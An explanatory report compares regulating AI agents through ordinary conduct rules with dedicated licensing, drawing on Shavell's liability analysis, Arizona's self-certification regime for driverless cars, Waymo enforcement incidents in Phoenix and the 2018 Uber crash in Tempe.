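# Regulating AI agents through existing conduct rules or through dedicated licensing

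## Conduct rules and licences: the two ways to regulate

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying goods or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Governments can regulate agents in two ways. They can hold the operator, the company or person that runs the agent and is legally responsible for it, to the laws that already apply to people doing the same thing, or they can forbid the agent's use until an authority approves it. Governments have tried both approaches mainly with driverless cars. Arizona relies mostly on ordinary traffic law, while California requires permits. Legislators now face the same choice for general-purpose agents, which are not specific to one task or field.

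### Four terms and one driver

Conduct rules are laws on how anyone doing an activity must behave. A speed limit, for example, applies to every driver, and the authorities act after someone breaks it, through a fine, a lawsuit or a prosecution. Licensing forbids an activity until an authority permits it, and the authority can later limit, suspend or withdraw the permission. Capability certification is a finding by a regulator or tester that a system can perform a task to a stated standard. In self-certification, a company formally states that its system meets the legal requirements, and the state accepts the statement without testing the system first.

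A teenager learning to drive encounters capability certification, licensing, conduct rules and self-certification. The examiner who passes her on the road test certifies that she can drive. The licence is separate, because the state can refuse it to someone who drives well but is too young, and can suspend it after a drunk-driving conviction without retesting the driver's skills. The speed limit applies to her whether or not she has a licence, and having one is no defence if she injures somebody. Her car is self-certified. In the United States, the manufacturer declares that a vehicle meets federal safety standards, and no government laboratory approves it first.

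The law already regulates people through both conduct rules and licences, which complicates a common argument for relying on conduct rules alone, that the law should simply treat a machine like a person. A person needs a licence to drive, so a state that applies its traffic code to a driverless car but requires no test or permit is applying only half of the human regime. There may be good reasons to drop the licensing requirement. An examiner can learn a lot about a person from a short road test, because someone who can merge safely in one town can nearly always do it in the next, and the examiner can assume that she recognises a child on a bicycle. The same test would reveal very little about software. But that is an argument about the value of the test, and it needs to be defended separately from equal treatment.

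### Shavell's four factors

The standard economic analysis of the choice is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), by Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, which the Journal of Legal Studies published in 1984. It compares liability, the duty to pay for harm after causing it, with safety regulation, which constrains behaviour whether or not harm has happened yet. Conduct rules and licensing correspond closely, but not exactly, to liability and regulation. A speed limit is a conduct rule, but it counts as regulation on Shavell's definition because the police can enforce it when nobody is hurt. Among the ways to enforce conduct rules, lawsuits depend most on harm, and licensing acts earlier than other kinds of regulation.

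Shavell's answer depends on four factors:

- **Knowledge of the risk.** A firm usually knows better than any official how its product fails and what a precaution would cost. Liability lets the firm use that knowledge, because a firm that expects to pay for harm will weigh the precaution itself. Regulation gains ground where the authority can learn things that no single firm can, for instance by pooling crash reports from a whole industry.
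- **Ability to pay.** A firm that could not cover the damage it might cause has less to lose than its victims do, and liability gives it too little reason for care.
- **The chance of escaping suit.** Victims may not sue when the harm falls thinly on many people, takes years to appear, or has no traceable cause. Firms that expect this will take fewer precautions.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts spend money when harm happens and someone sues. A licensing office has to examine every applicant, including the careful ones who would never have hurt anybody.

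Knowledge and administrative costs tend to favour liability, while regulation is favoured when firms cannot pay for the harm they cause or when victims do not sue. Shavell thought the law of the time broadly followed this pattern, with lawsuits mostly handling ordinary accidents and direct regulation covering serious hazards to health or the environment.

An example shows how much a firm's ability to pay matters. Suppose the firm's activity has a 1% chance of causing $50 million in harm, and a $300,000 precaution would cut that chance to 0.2%.

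| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to victims | 1% × $50 million = $500,000 | 0.2% × $50 million = $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Expected liability of a firm with $10 million in assets | 1% × $10 million = $100,000 | 0.2% × $10 million = $20,000 | $80,000 |

The precaution is worth taking because it costs $300,000 and prevents $400,000 of expected harm. But a court cannot collect more than the $10 million the firm owns, so the precaution saves the firm only $80,000, and the firm skips it. In this example, the firm would need assets of at least $37.5 million for the precaution to pay for itself. Shavell and other economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

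Compulsory insurance solves part of this problem. An insurer that had to cover the full $50 million would charge roughly $400,000 less to a firm that took the precaution, provided the insurer could check. A licence can go further and make the precaution a condition of operating, whatever the firm's wealth. But the regulator then has to know what the precaution costs and how much expected harm it prevents. If the precaution cost $500,000, requiring it would waste $100,000, and the firm is most likely to know the true cost.

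A low chance of being caught weakens the incentive in the same way. Suppose the firm has unlimited assets, but victims trace the harm to it and sue only half the time. The precaution then saves it $200,000 in expected liability, which is still less than the $300,000 price. Fines can also be too weak. If a conduct rule requires the precaution and sets a $1 million fine for disobeying, and inspectors catch one offender in ten, the expected fine is $100,000 and the firm saves money by disobeying. Legislators can respond by raising the fine above $3 million, but small assets limit how far this works. If inspectors catch only one offender in fifty, the fine would have to exceed $15 million, which the firm with $10 million cannot pay. Below a 3% chance of detection, no fine would make that firm comply.

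None of this shows that licensing is better. Shavell (1984) modelled the choice formally in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* and found that both tools fall short, regulation because the regulator lacks perfect information and liability because firms may escape suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better than relying on either alone. In *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, Shavell (2011) pointed out that liability also has a practical advantage over taxes on risky activity. The state does not have to estimate the expected harm in advance, because the injurer pays for whatever harm occurs.

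Another argument for setting rules in advance, even for firms that can be found and can pay damages, is that courts make mistakes. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argued that unpredictable lawsuits discourage firms from entering a market or trying something new, and that a state can sometimes do better by studying the risk beforehand, setting a standard, and reducing or removing liability for firms that comply. On this view a company might welcome a safety standard, but victims bear the loss if the standard turns out to be wrong.

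### The case against licensing

Delay is the most familiar complaint about licensing, and the federal vehicle regulator has conceded a version of it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces safety standards that mostly date from a time when every car had a human driver, so a company that wants to sell a car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption. The exemption works as a licence, since NHTSA must announce the application, take public comments and publish a decision. In its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), NHTSA wrote that its traditional method had "proven inadequate" for handling automated vehicle applications promptly. The agency had been trying to write fixed terms for a vehicle's whole life while the software kept changing, and it repeatedly had to ask applicants for more information.

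In June 2025 NHTSA switched to exemptions with operating terms that it can revise as the system develops. The first grant for commercial robotaxis came thirteen months later, on July 30, 2026. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*, it lets Zoox run 2,500 vehicles for two years under closer federal oversight. The episode supports the complaint about delay, but it also suggests that some of the delay came from how the permission was designed and that a regulator can fix that part. How much the remaining delay matters depends on whether the new product is safer or more useful than what it would replace, which is often what the regulator is trying to find out.

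A second complaint is capture, the tendency of regulation to end up serving the firms under it. The economist George Stigler made the classic case in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), which argued that industries seek regulation for their own benefit, and that control over who may enter a market is among the things they most want from the state. A licence gives the state that kind of control. Companies bargained over permit terms at a July 2026 hearing in Washington, DC on a bill to create permits for driverless services. The Eno Center for Transportation reported that Uber and Lyft asked for explicit language to let driverless cars operate on their existing ride-hailing networks, while Waymo and Tesla saw no need for it. Industry representatives objected to caps on vehicle numbers and to a tax on miles travelled, which would fund a labour support fund and the local transit agency.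 In California, the Teamsters union sued state agencies over rules that open the roads to driverless trucks.

The hearing illustrates that a permit's terms can settle questions about jobs and market share as well as safety. Unions and transit agencies have their own interests in those terms, some of them reasonable, and the lobbying here is far from proof that anyone has captured a regulator.

The hardest objection to licensing AI systems is that regulators may certify competence they cannot measure. By law, a federal vehicle standard must be practicable and objective, with test procedures that let manufacturers check their own compliance. NHTSA began the process of writing such a standard for driving competence only on March 10, 2026. In July it announced a three-year, $5 million research consortium to develop performance standards, and Advocates for Highway & Auto Safety, a campaign group,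 warned that the consortium's work should not replace binding federal rules. Until a standard exists, an official who approves a driving system relies on judgement, the company's own evidence, or both, and the approval may reassure the public more than it should.

Regulators can partly get round this by using safety cases. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a defined use. The company writes it because, on Shavell's first factor, the company knows more about the risks. The regulator then checks the argument, which is easier than inventing a test. This works only as well as the checking is done, and if an agency files safety cases unread, companies are in effect certifying themselves.

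### Who regulates what on American roads

In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle, and the states regulate the driver and the driving. NHTSA sets vehicle standards, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. NHTSA also investigates defects, oversees recalls and collects crash reports. States license drivers, register vehicles and enforce traffic law. A driverless car does not fit this division because its driver is part of the vehicle. Federal law treats the automated driving system as motor vehicle equipment, subject to recall, yet the system does a job for which a state would require a human to hold a licence. Federal and state enforcement also overlap. Fischer (2026), in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*, notes the federal view that a traffic violation by an automated vehicle can be evidence of a safety defect.

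Two technical terms recur in the rules of both levels. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, such as roads, places, speeds and weather. One system's domain might be the mapped streets of a single city, below a certain speed and without snow. Such a domain resembles a daylight-only restriction on a human driver's licence, except that the company usually sets the limits itself. The minimal risk condition is the safe state, usually a stop, that a driverless vehicle must reach if its system fails. Whether a stop is safe depends on where it happens, since a stopped car can block a fire engine.

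Federal officials have no general power to approve a driving system before it goes on the road, so they depend heavily on information collected afterwards. Before 2021 this came haphazardly from press reports, police referrals and companies that chose to report. NHTSA then issued the Standing General Order, which requires companies to report crashes. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025 and binds named manufacturers and operators. It covers automated driving systems, which can do the whole driving task in at least some conditions, and simpler assistance systems that steer and brake while a human stays fully engaged.

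The order applies if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, so handing control back at the last moment does not exempt a company from reporting. Companies have five days after learning of a crash to report it if someone died or went to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck, an airbag deployed or, for automated driving systems, a vehicle needed towing. For automated driving systems, companies must also file monthly reports of less serious crashes, mainly those with expected property damage above $1,000. An allegation of a crash is enough to start the reporting deadline. Companies must also report crashes in which the automated car touched nothing but may have contributed, for example by braking sharply.

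NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. Because these penalties are large and a crash that requires a tow truck is hard to hide, the order directly addresses weak detection. Its main gap is in public access, since companies may ask to keep confidential the software version, the crash narrative, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain. From June to the end of 2025, the agency received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems. NHTSA wrote that by July 2026 its follow-up on reports under the amended order, for both kinds of system, had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

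By early September 2026 Congress was considering several proposals but had passed no law changing the division of authority between Washington and the states. The SELF DRIVE Act would be the first federal statute on the safety of self-driving vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). It would stop states from enforcing laws that block the making or sale of a self-driving vehicle whose maker has the required federal safety case. States would keep their powers over traffic, registration, inspection and insurance, and injured people could still sue, according to PolicyRisk's bill summary. A House subcommittee advanced the bill 12 to 11 on February 10. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her sponsorship and voted no.

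Federal rules for driverless trucks got further, as part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion bill on roads, transit, rail and highway safety. Despite its title, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a bill that had cleared only a House committee, by 62 votes to 2. The bill's truck provisions would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that a driverless truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, also asked Congress for a voluntary national pilot programme that could override state laws (Holland & Knight, 2026). On September 1 Congress instead extended the existing transport law through December 11 (APTA, *Congress Passes Continuing Resolution and Surface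 Transportation Authorization Extension Act*, 2026). The department's national strategy, published two days later, left the division of powers unchanged, so each state could still decide whether a driverless car needed its permission to operate.

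## Arizona: driverless cars under ordinary traffic law

In Arizona, a company can put cars with no human driver on public roads after filing two documents with the state, without needing official approval. The cars must obey the same traffic laws as other vehicles, and the police can ticket the company when a car breaks one.

### From executive order to statute

Governor Doug Ducey signed Arizona's first rules on self-driving cars, Executive Order 2015-09, in August 2015. He updated them on March 1, 2018 with Executive Order 2018-04, which set the conditions that still apply. According to the Arizona Senate's fact sheet for lawmakers, *autonomous vehicles*, the vehicles must meet federal safety standards, reach a minimal risk condition if the driving system fails, be capable of obeying traffic law, and have the usual title, registration, licensing and insurance. The order also told the Department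 of Public Safety, the state police, to write a protocol for dealing with driverless cars after a crash, which the department issued on May 14, 2018. Between the order and the protocol, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and Uber then left the state, according to Phoenix New Times.

In 2021 the legislature turned much of the 2018 order into statute, according to a timeline in the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. The House passed the bill 59 to 0. Companies mainly gained stability, because a new governor can revoke an executive order alone but needs the legislature to repeal a statute. The rules are now chapter 32 of title 28 of the Arizona Revised Statutes.

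### The two documents

Most of Arizona's scheme is in section 28-9702, *Operation of autonomous vehicles*. It begins with the general rule that all federal and state laws apply to autonomous vehicles, with or without a human driver. The section requires no filing if a licensed person in the car can take over the driving. Otherwise, the company must submit two documents.

One is a law enforcement interaction plan, which goes to both the transport department and the state police. It has to address every element of the 2018 protocol, so that officers and firefighters know how to deal with the car and whom to contact about insurance and citations. The other is a written statement to the transport department, in which the company acknowledges four things:

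- **Federal standards.** Where federal law requires it, the car's driving system complies with federal law and safety standards, and the car carries the certification labels, including a reference to any federal exemption.
- **Failure.** If the system fails and can no longer do the whole driving task, the car will reach a minimal risk condition.
- **Traffic law.** The car is capable of complying with Arizona's traffic and vehicle safety laws, and the person who submits the statement may receive a citation or other penalty if it fails to.
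- **Paperwork.** The car meets the state's title, registration, licensing and insurance requirements.

Under the third item, traffic citations go to whoever filed the statement, because software cannot receive a citation or pay a fine. When the driving system is on, Arizona treats it as the driver under traffic law and exempts it from driver's licence requirements.

If a company skips either document, the department may immediately order it to stop driverless operation until it files. But the section doesn't let the department reject a complete statement that it doubts, and it requires no test or waiting period. The section also sets no penalty for a false statement, though general laws on false filings may apply. In *Autonomous Vehicles Thrive in Arizona's Free-Market Fast Lane*, published by the Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank, Norman (2025) wrote that 13 companies had "obtained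 permission" from the state. The Arizona Department of Transportation says the companies on its list "have submitted" to test, which is closer to what the law requires.

Arizona combines self-certification with conduct rules, several of which the 2021 act adapted to cars without drivers. For example, a driverless car that hits somebody must stop at or near the scene, and either the car or its owner must report the crash to the police.

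| | Human driver | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Before driving | Passes the state's tests and gets a licence | The company files a statement and an interaction plan |
| On the road | Traffic law applies | Traffic law applies |
| Who gets the ticket | The driver | Whoever filed the statement |
| After a crash with injuries | The driver stops, gives details and helps | The car stops, the car or its owner calls the police, and the owner gives details |
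| After repeated violations | The state can suspend the licence | There is no licence to suspend, but the department can act against an unsafe vehicle's registration |

Carrying paying passengers requires a separate permit. Arizona regulates driverless ride services as transportation network companies, the legal category for firms like Uber and Lyft, but exempts them from provisions that make sense only for human drivers. The permit licenses the ride business and involves no test of how the cars drive.

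### Limits on the regulators

The legislature also shielded driverless cars from other rules. Under section 28-9707, *Traffic or motor vehicle laws; autonomous vehicles*, no state traffic law may prohibit autonomous vehicles, or require a human driver in a fully autonomous one, as long as the company complies with the chapter. The Arizona Legislature's *Autonomous vehicles; fees prohibited; exceptions; enforcement* (2026) bars cities and counties from imposing taxes, fees or any other requirement on driverless cars. Phoenix could not, for example, pass an ordinance to keep them away from schools at closing time. Only the transport department and the state police may enforce the chapter, and neither may adopt rules that are unreasonable or unduly burdensome.

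Once a company has filed its papers, the transport department can restrict its cars on safety grounds only through the procedure in section 28-9708, the Arizona Legislature's *Enforcement* (2025):

1. If evidence indicates that a vehicle is probably in unsafe mechanical condition and likely to endanger people, the department may ask the company for information. The company can answer with documents, a meeting or a demonstration.
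2. If the department then concludes that the vehicle is unsafe and endangers people, it may send a notice that it intends to suspend the registration or restrict the vehicle's operation. The notice must include its reasons and evidence.
3. The company can certify that it has dealt with the problem and explain how. If it disputes the finding, it has ten days to request a hearing, which must take place within 60 days of the request, and it can go to court afterwards.
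4. If the company misses the deadline for certifying, or the department finds the certification untrue, the department suspends or restricts the vehicle. It must lift the restriction when it receives the required certification.

"Safe mechanical condition" is an awkward test for software, because a car with good brakes and tyres may still drive into oncoming traffic. The procedure mentions adjustments to the driving system as one way to fix a problem, so the department could argue that the test covers software faults, but a company could contest that.

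The procedure also deals with vehicles individually, although a software fault is likely to be in every car running the same version. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 500 cars in the Phoenix area in early 2026, according to Axios Phoenix. In a contested case, up to 70 days could pass between the notice and the hearing, and section 28-9708 does not specify whether the car can stay on the road in the meantime. The restriction ends with a certification from the company, so Arizona relies on self-certification both when cars first go on the road and when they return to it.

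### The Phoenix stop of June 2024

On June 19, 2024, a Phoenix police officer stopped a driverless Waymo that had been heading east in the westbound lanes beside some construction near Seventh Avenue and Osborn Road. In body camera video published in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo gets pulled over by police*, the officer said that the car "takes off in the intersection" when signalled to stop. The car pulled into a parking lot and connected the officer by intercom to a Waymo employee.

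Waymo blamed inconsistent construction signs. It said the car could not get back into the correct lane for about 30 seconds and then moved forward to clear the intersection. The incident lasted about a minute. According to McKay's *Phoenix Police Pull Over Waymo Vehicle for Wrong-Way Driving*, the officer issued no ticket, and the dispatch record reads "UNABLE TO ISSUE CITATION TO COMPUTER".

The law did allow a citation, because a company that files the written statement accepts that it may receive one. Phoenix police told FOX 10 that they can cite Waymo but rarely need to.

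California's experience suggests why ticketing a company might still be hard in practice. Phil Ting, the former legislator who sponsored California's law on citing driverless cars, first wanted officers to ticket the cars as they ticket people. But the courts "didn't really know how to handle them", he told the Phoenix public radio station KJZZ in *California will be able to cite autonomous vehicles for traffic violations* (2026). California chose instead to send notices of violations to its Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues the companies' permits and can withdraw them. Arizona's transport department issues no permit of that kind. Ting said that nobody from Arizona had contacted him about the law.

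A single stop supports only limited conclusions. If the signs really were confusing, an officer might have let a human driver off with a warning too. An ordinary traffic fine would be trivial to Alphabet, so a ticket would matter mostly as a record. A human driver's tickets can add up to a suspended licence, but Arizona's chapter on autonomous vehicles sets no cumulative penalty for a company's tickets.

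### Enforcement since then

There appears to be no public count of the citations Arizona police have issued to Waymo or any other driverless-car company, and the chapter does not require anyone to keep such a count.

The closest evidence comes from local reporters, who spent six months collecting police reports on Waymo crashes in five Phoenix-area cities. Staal (2025), in *What happens when a Waymo is at fault in a crash?*, reported that officers found the Waymo not at fault in 87% of 71 crashes. In the other nine or so, they blamed the car or reached no clear finding. This tally would miss violations that don't end in a crash, like the wrong-way driving in 2024.

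Federal regulators were more active. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation after 22 reports of Waymo cars crashing, behaving unexpectedly or possibly breaking traffic laws. The number of incidents grew to 31, 14 of them in Arizona, according to McKay. Waymo issued two voluntary recalls that year after crashes in the Phoenix area, according to ABC15's *What happens when a Waymo gets confused?*. Shepardson's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* reports that NHTSA closed the case after 14 months without further action, citing its own data analysis and two Waymo recalls. A recall can correct a fault across a whole fleet, which a ticket can't do, so Arizona's light regime depends a good deal on a federal agency that can order recalls.

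The next widely reported incident was on November 20, 2026, at a crash scene on Glendale Avenue where two people had been seriously injured. Police said a driverless Waymo drove through their tape and got stuck in the intersection, and that Waymo's support staff guided it out remotely after an officer contacted them. According to Waymo, however, an officer had strung tape from a traffic pole to the bumper of a patrol car while the Waymo waited to turn right. The company said the tape came loose and fell to the ground, and the car inched forward, then stopped when the officer stepped in front of it and signalled.

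Focal News' *Waymo Robotaxi Crosses Police Tape at Phoenix Crash Scene* (2026) reports both versions and mentions no citation. A human driver who did what the police describe could reasonably expect a ticket, though on Waymo's version there may have been little to cite. Days earlier, Waymo had paused freeway rides in Phoenix and elsewhere after a decision by California's regulator, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Freeway Robotaxi Service in Phoenix and Other Markets* (2026).

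The car's cameras could probably show which account is right, but Waymo controls the video. Focal News' *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) described several crashes in which other drivers hit a Waymo and fled. In one, in Chandler in 2023, a passenger photographed the fleeing car's licence plate. Officers repeatedly asked Waymo for its video but never received it, and the case went inactive. Waymo cited privacy and said it generally requires a warrant or court order. The privacy concern is fair, since the cars film the street all day, and warrants are an ordinary police tool. But Waymo was the victim in these cases. Police will often need the same kind of video to prove a violation by a Waymo, and the company will then have less reason to volunteer it.

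### The argument for Arizona's model

Norman defends the model mainly for its speed and certainty. He wrote that driverless cars in California took over two years to get from proposal to road because companies had to deal with several agencies. In Arizona a company knows in advance what it must file. The transport department has only the powers the statute gives it, data reporting requirements are minimal, and no city can add its own permit. He borrows the policy writer Adam Thierer's idea of "permissionless innovation", meaning that new technology should be allowed by default and people who want to restrict it in advance should have to explain why.

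This argument is strongest if the cars are safer than human drivers, because delay then leads to more injuries. The researcher David Kidd, who discussed his findings with KJZZ (2026), found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes per mile in Phoenix than human drivers. Norman cites similar figures from Waymo. But these figures cover only Waymo's cars, which the company also runs in San Francisco and Los Angeles, where it needs permits. A good record in Phoenix is evidence that Arizona did not need a permit system to get safe cars from Waymo. It is much weaker evidence about a careless company, which could get onto the road by filing the same two documents.

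Kidd also pointed out that the government does not require companies to report how many miles their driverless cars travel. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and without it nobody could calculate the crash rate that is the best evidence for Arizona's approach. Another company could decline to publish its mileage. Waymo itself declined to tell ABC15 how many people remotely assist its cars, or to let reporters watch them work.

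Certainty also carries a political risk. If officials have few ways to respond to a problem, legislators may pass blunter restrictions. Ting said that companies cooperated on California's law partly because they knew the alternative could have been a ban. In 2025 an Arizona senator proposed something close to a ban.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Senator Bravo's SB 1466, *autonomous vehicles* (Arizona Senate, 2025), would have limited the definition of an autonomous vehicle to cars that need a human to take over on request. It would have barred autonomous vehicles from carrying paying passengers and required a licensed safety operator in any that carried goods. It would have ended Waymo's business in the state. The bill died on June 27, 2025 (BillTrack50, 2025).

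Senator Bolick's SB 1417, the Arizona Senate's *autonomous vehicles; safety; data* (2026), would have replaced most of the self-certification model with licensing and capability certification. Each company would have needed the transport department's approval for its operational design domain and service area. Driverless cars would have had to pass tests of how they handle pedestrians, cyclists and motorcycles, including detecting a motorcycle in poor light. Companies would have needed at least $5 million in liability cover per occurrence and faced civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation per day. The bill does not appear to have become law. The last action listed on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *autonomous vehicles; safety; data* (2026), is a second reading in the Senate on January 28.

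NHTSA had not yet written a federal standard for driving competence, so a state transport department would have had to invent its own tests to apply the approval requirements. Companies would also have needed approval for every material change, including software updates. The bill set no deadline for the department to decide, so a company might have had to wait to install a safety fix.

Other parts of the bill dealt directly with the weaknesses in Arizona's enforcement and did not depend on an approval process, so the legislature could adopt them while keeping the rest of its model. Companies would have had to report their mileage, collisions and near misses every quarter and give investigators access to crash data on request. The bill would also have made the registered manufacturer or operator the legal driver in place of the software, removing any doubt about whom to ticket on Osborn Road.

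## Uber's test cars in California and Arizona, 2016 to 2018

Uber refused to apply for a permit to test its cars in California and moved them to Arizona. It later got the permit and tested in both states at once, so the same company and software operated under both regulatory approaches. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

### The permit Uber refused

California had required a permit for testing self-driving cars on public roads since September 2014. On December 14, 2016, Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco without one. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Uber that same day to stop until it had a permit, as Fortune's *California Tells Uber to Halt Its Fleet of Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reported.

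California's testing rules, which Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprinted, covered vehicles with technology capable of driving without "active physical control or monitoring" by a person, and excluded driver-assistance systems. Uber argued that its cars needed constant monitoring and so, like a Tesla, fell outside the rules. But the same rules required a trained person in the driver's seat of every test car. If needing a person exempted a car, hardly any test car would have needed a permit.

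A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, saying that Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported that the department's director also promised to speed up any application from Uber. Applying was a small burden, as Consumer Watchdog's *Uber scores permit to test self-driving cars in California* put the fee at $150 and the wait at as little as 72 hours.

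Uber took the cars to Arizona instead. Governor Doug Ducey tweeted, "This is what OVER-regulation looks like!" Arizona's 2015 executive order required no application and asked only that someone inside or outside the car be able to direct its movement if necessary.

In March 2017 Uber gave in and got the California permit, which covered two Volvos and 48 backup drivers, according to KQED's *Now, Was That So Hard?*. A year later it had about 20 cars in San Francisco, according to Said's *Uber Won't Renew Driverless Permit in California After Fatal Crash*, and 40 in Tempe, a city next to Phoenix.

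### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates transport accidents and makes recommendations but cannot regulate or punish anyone. The following account comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An Uber Volvo was approaching at about 45 mph. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with one employee behind the wheel to take over if needed. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

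| Seconds before impact | Speed | Software's classification of Herzberg | Software's prediction of her path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the two |
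| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. The software also wasn't designed to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted such a crossing from her movement only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

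The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than about 0.71 g or for a very abrupt change in braking. It had programmed the car to wait one second before braking, to avoid violent stops for false alarms and to give the human time to take over, but the car did not warn the human when that second began. If the hazard was still there afterwards, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

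The car could have braked much harder. Based on the speeds in the report, it was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the emergency began. Tempe police found that it could brake at 0.92 g there, and at that rate it needed about 68 feet to stop. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so it might still have hit her, but far more slowly.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving, because its engineers worried about radar interference and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with the factory system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British laboratory, Thatcham Research, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

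That left the safety driver to stop the car. Phone records showed that a television show was streaming on her personal phone for the whole trip. The cabin camera showed her looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving, including 23 glances in the last three minutes. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again one second before. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no input. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard as late as about two seconds before impact.

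### What Uber's safety management lacked

The Uber unit that ran the tests had more than 1,000 staff but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also acted as safety manager, without experience in that role.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which let it put more cars on the road. GM's Cruise kept two people in its cars, according to Fortune (2019). Psychologists have repeatedly found that people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and get worse as the machine improves. The Tempe driver had covered the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

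Uber had reason to expect both the driver's inattention and the software's failure to handle a jaywalker. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, fired nine and retrained the rest. But supervisors seldom looked at the cabin video unless somebody had reported a problem, and the NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's. Drivers often met jaywalkers, so Uber trained them on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Yet the software it tested on the same streets made no allowance for jaywalking.

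Uber's crash record would not have alerted an outsider to a problem. In 18 months its test cars were in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber. A better indicator was how often drivers had to take over. Said cited a New York Times report that Uber was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona. Waymo's cars in California averaged about 5,600 miles, though the two companies may have counted interventions differently.

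### Whom the law reached

Uber stopped all road testing the day after the crash. A week later Ducey suspended its testing in Arizona, calling the video of the crash "disturbing and alarming". Arizona had no permit to withdraw, so it was not clear how he would enforce the suspension (WAER, 2018). Uber did have a permit in California, which it let lapse on March 31. The California DMV wrote that any new application would have to address the investigations in Arizona.

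Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019 the Yavapai County attorney, Sheila Polk, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The prosecutor's office for the Phoenix area had passed her the case because it had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving. A grand jury indicted the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

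Only the employee was prosecuted. Ordinary traffic rules applied easily to both the employee and Herzberg, since Arizona forbids drivers to watch video and requires pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk to give way. Herzberg had stepped out in front of a moving car, and the NTSB thought the methamphetamine in her blood had possibly impaired her judgement. But no traffic rule specified how many people a company had to put in a test car or whether it had to check on them. Uber also broke no federal standard by switching off Volvo's braking system, because none required it.

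Civil liability covered those decisions, since a court could have found them negligent. Uber could also afford to pay damages, so it was not judgment-proof. But the case settled, so no court examined Uber's decisions, and the size of the payment is unknown. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strong an incentive liability created. The public learned what had happened from an NTSB report, which federal law bars as evidence in damages suits.

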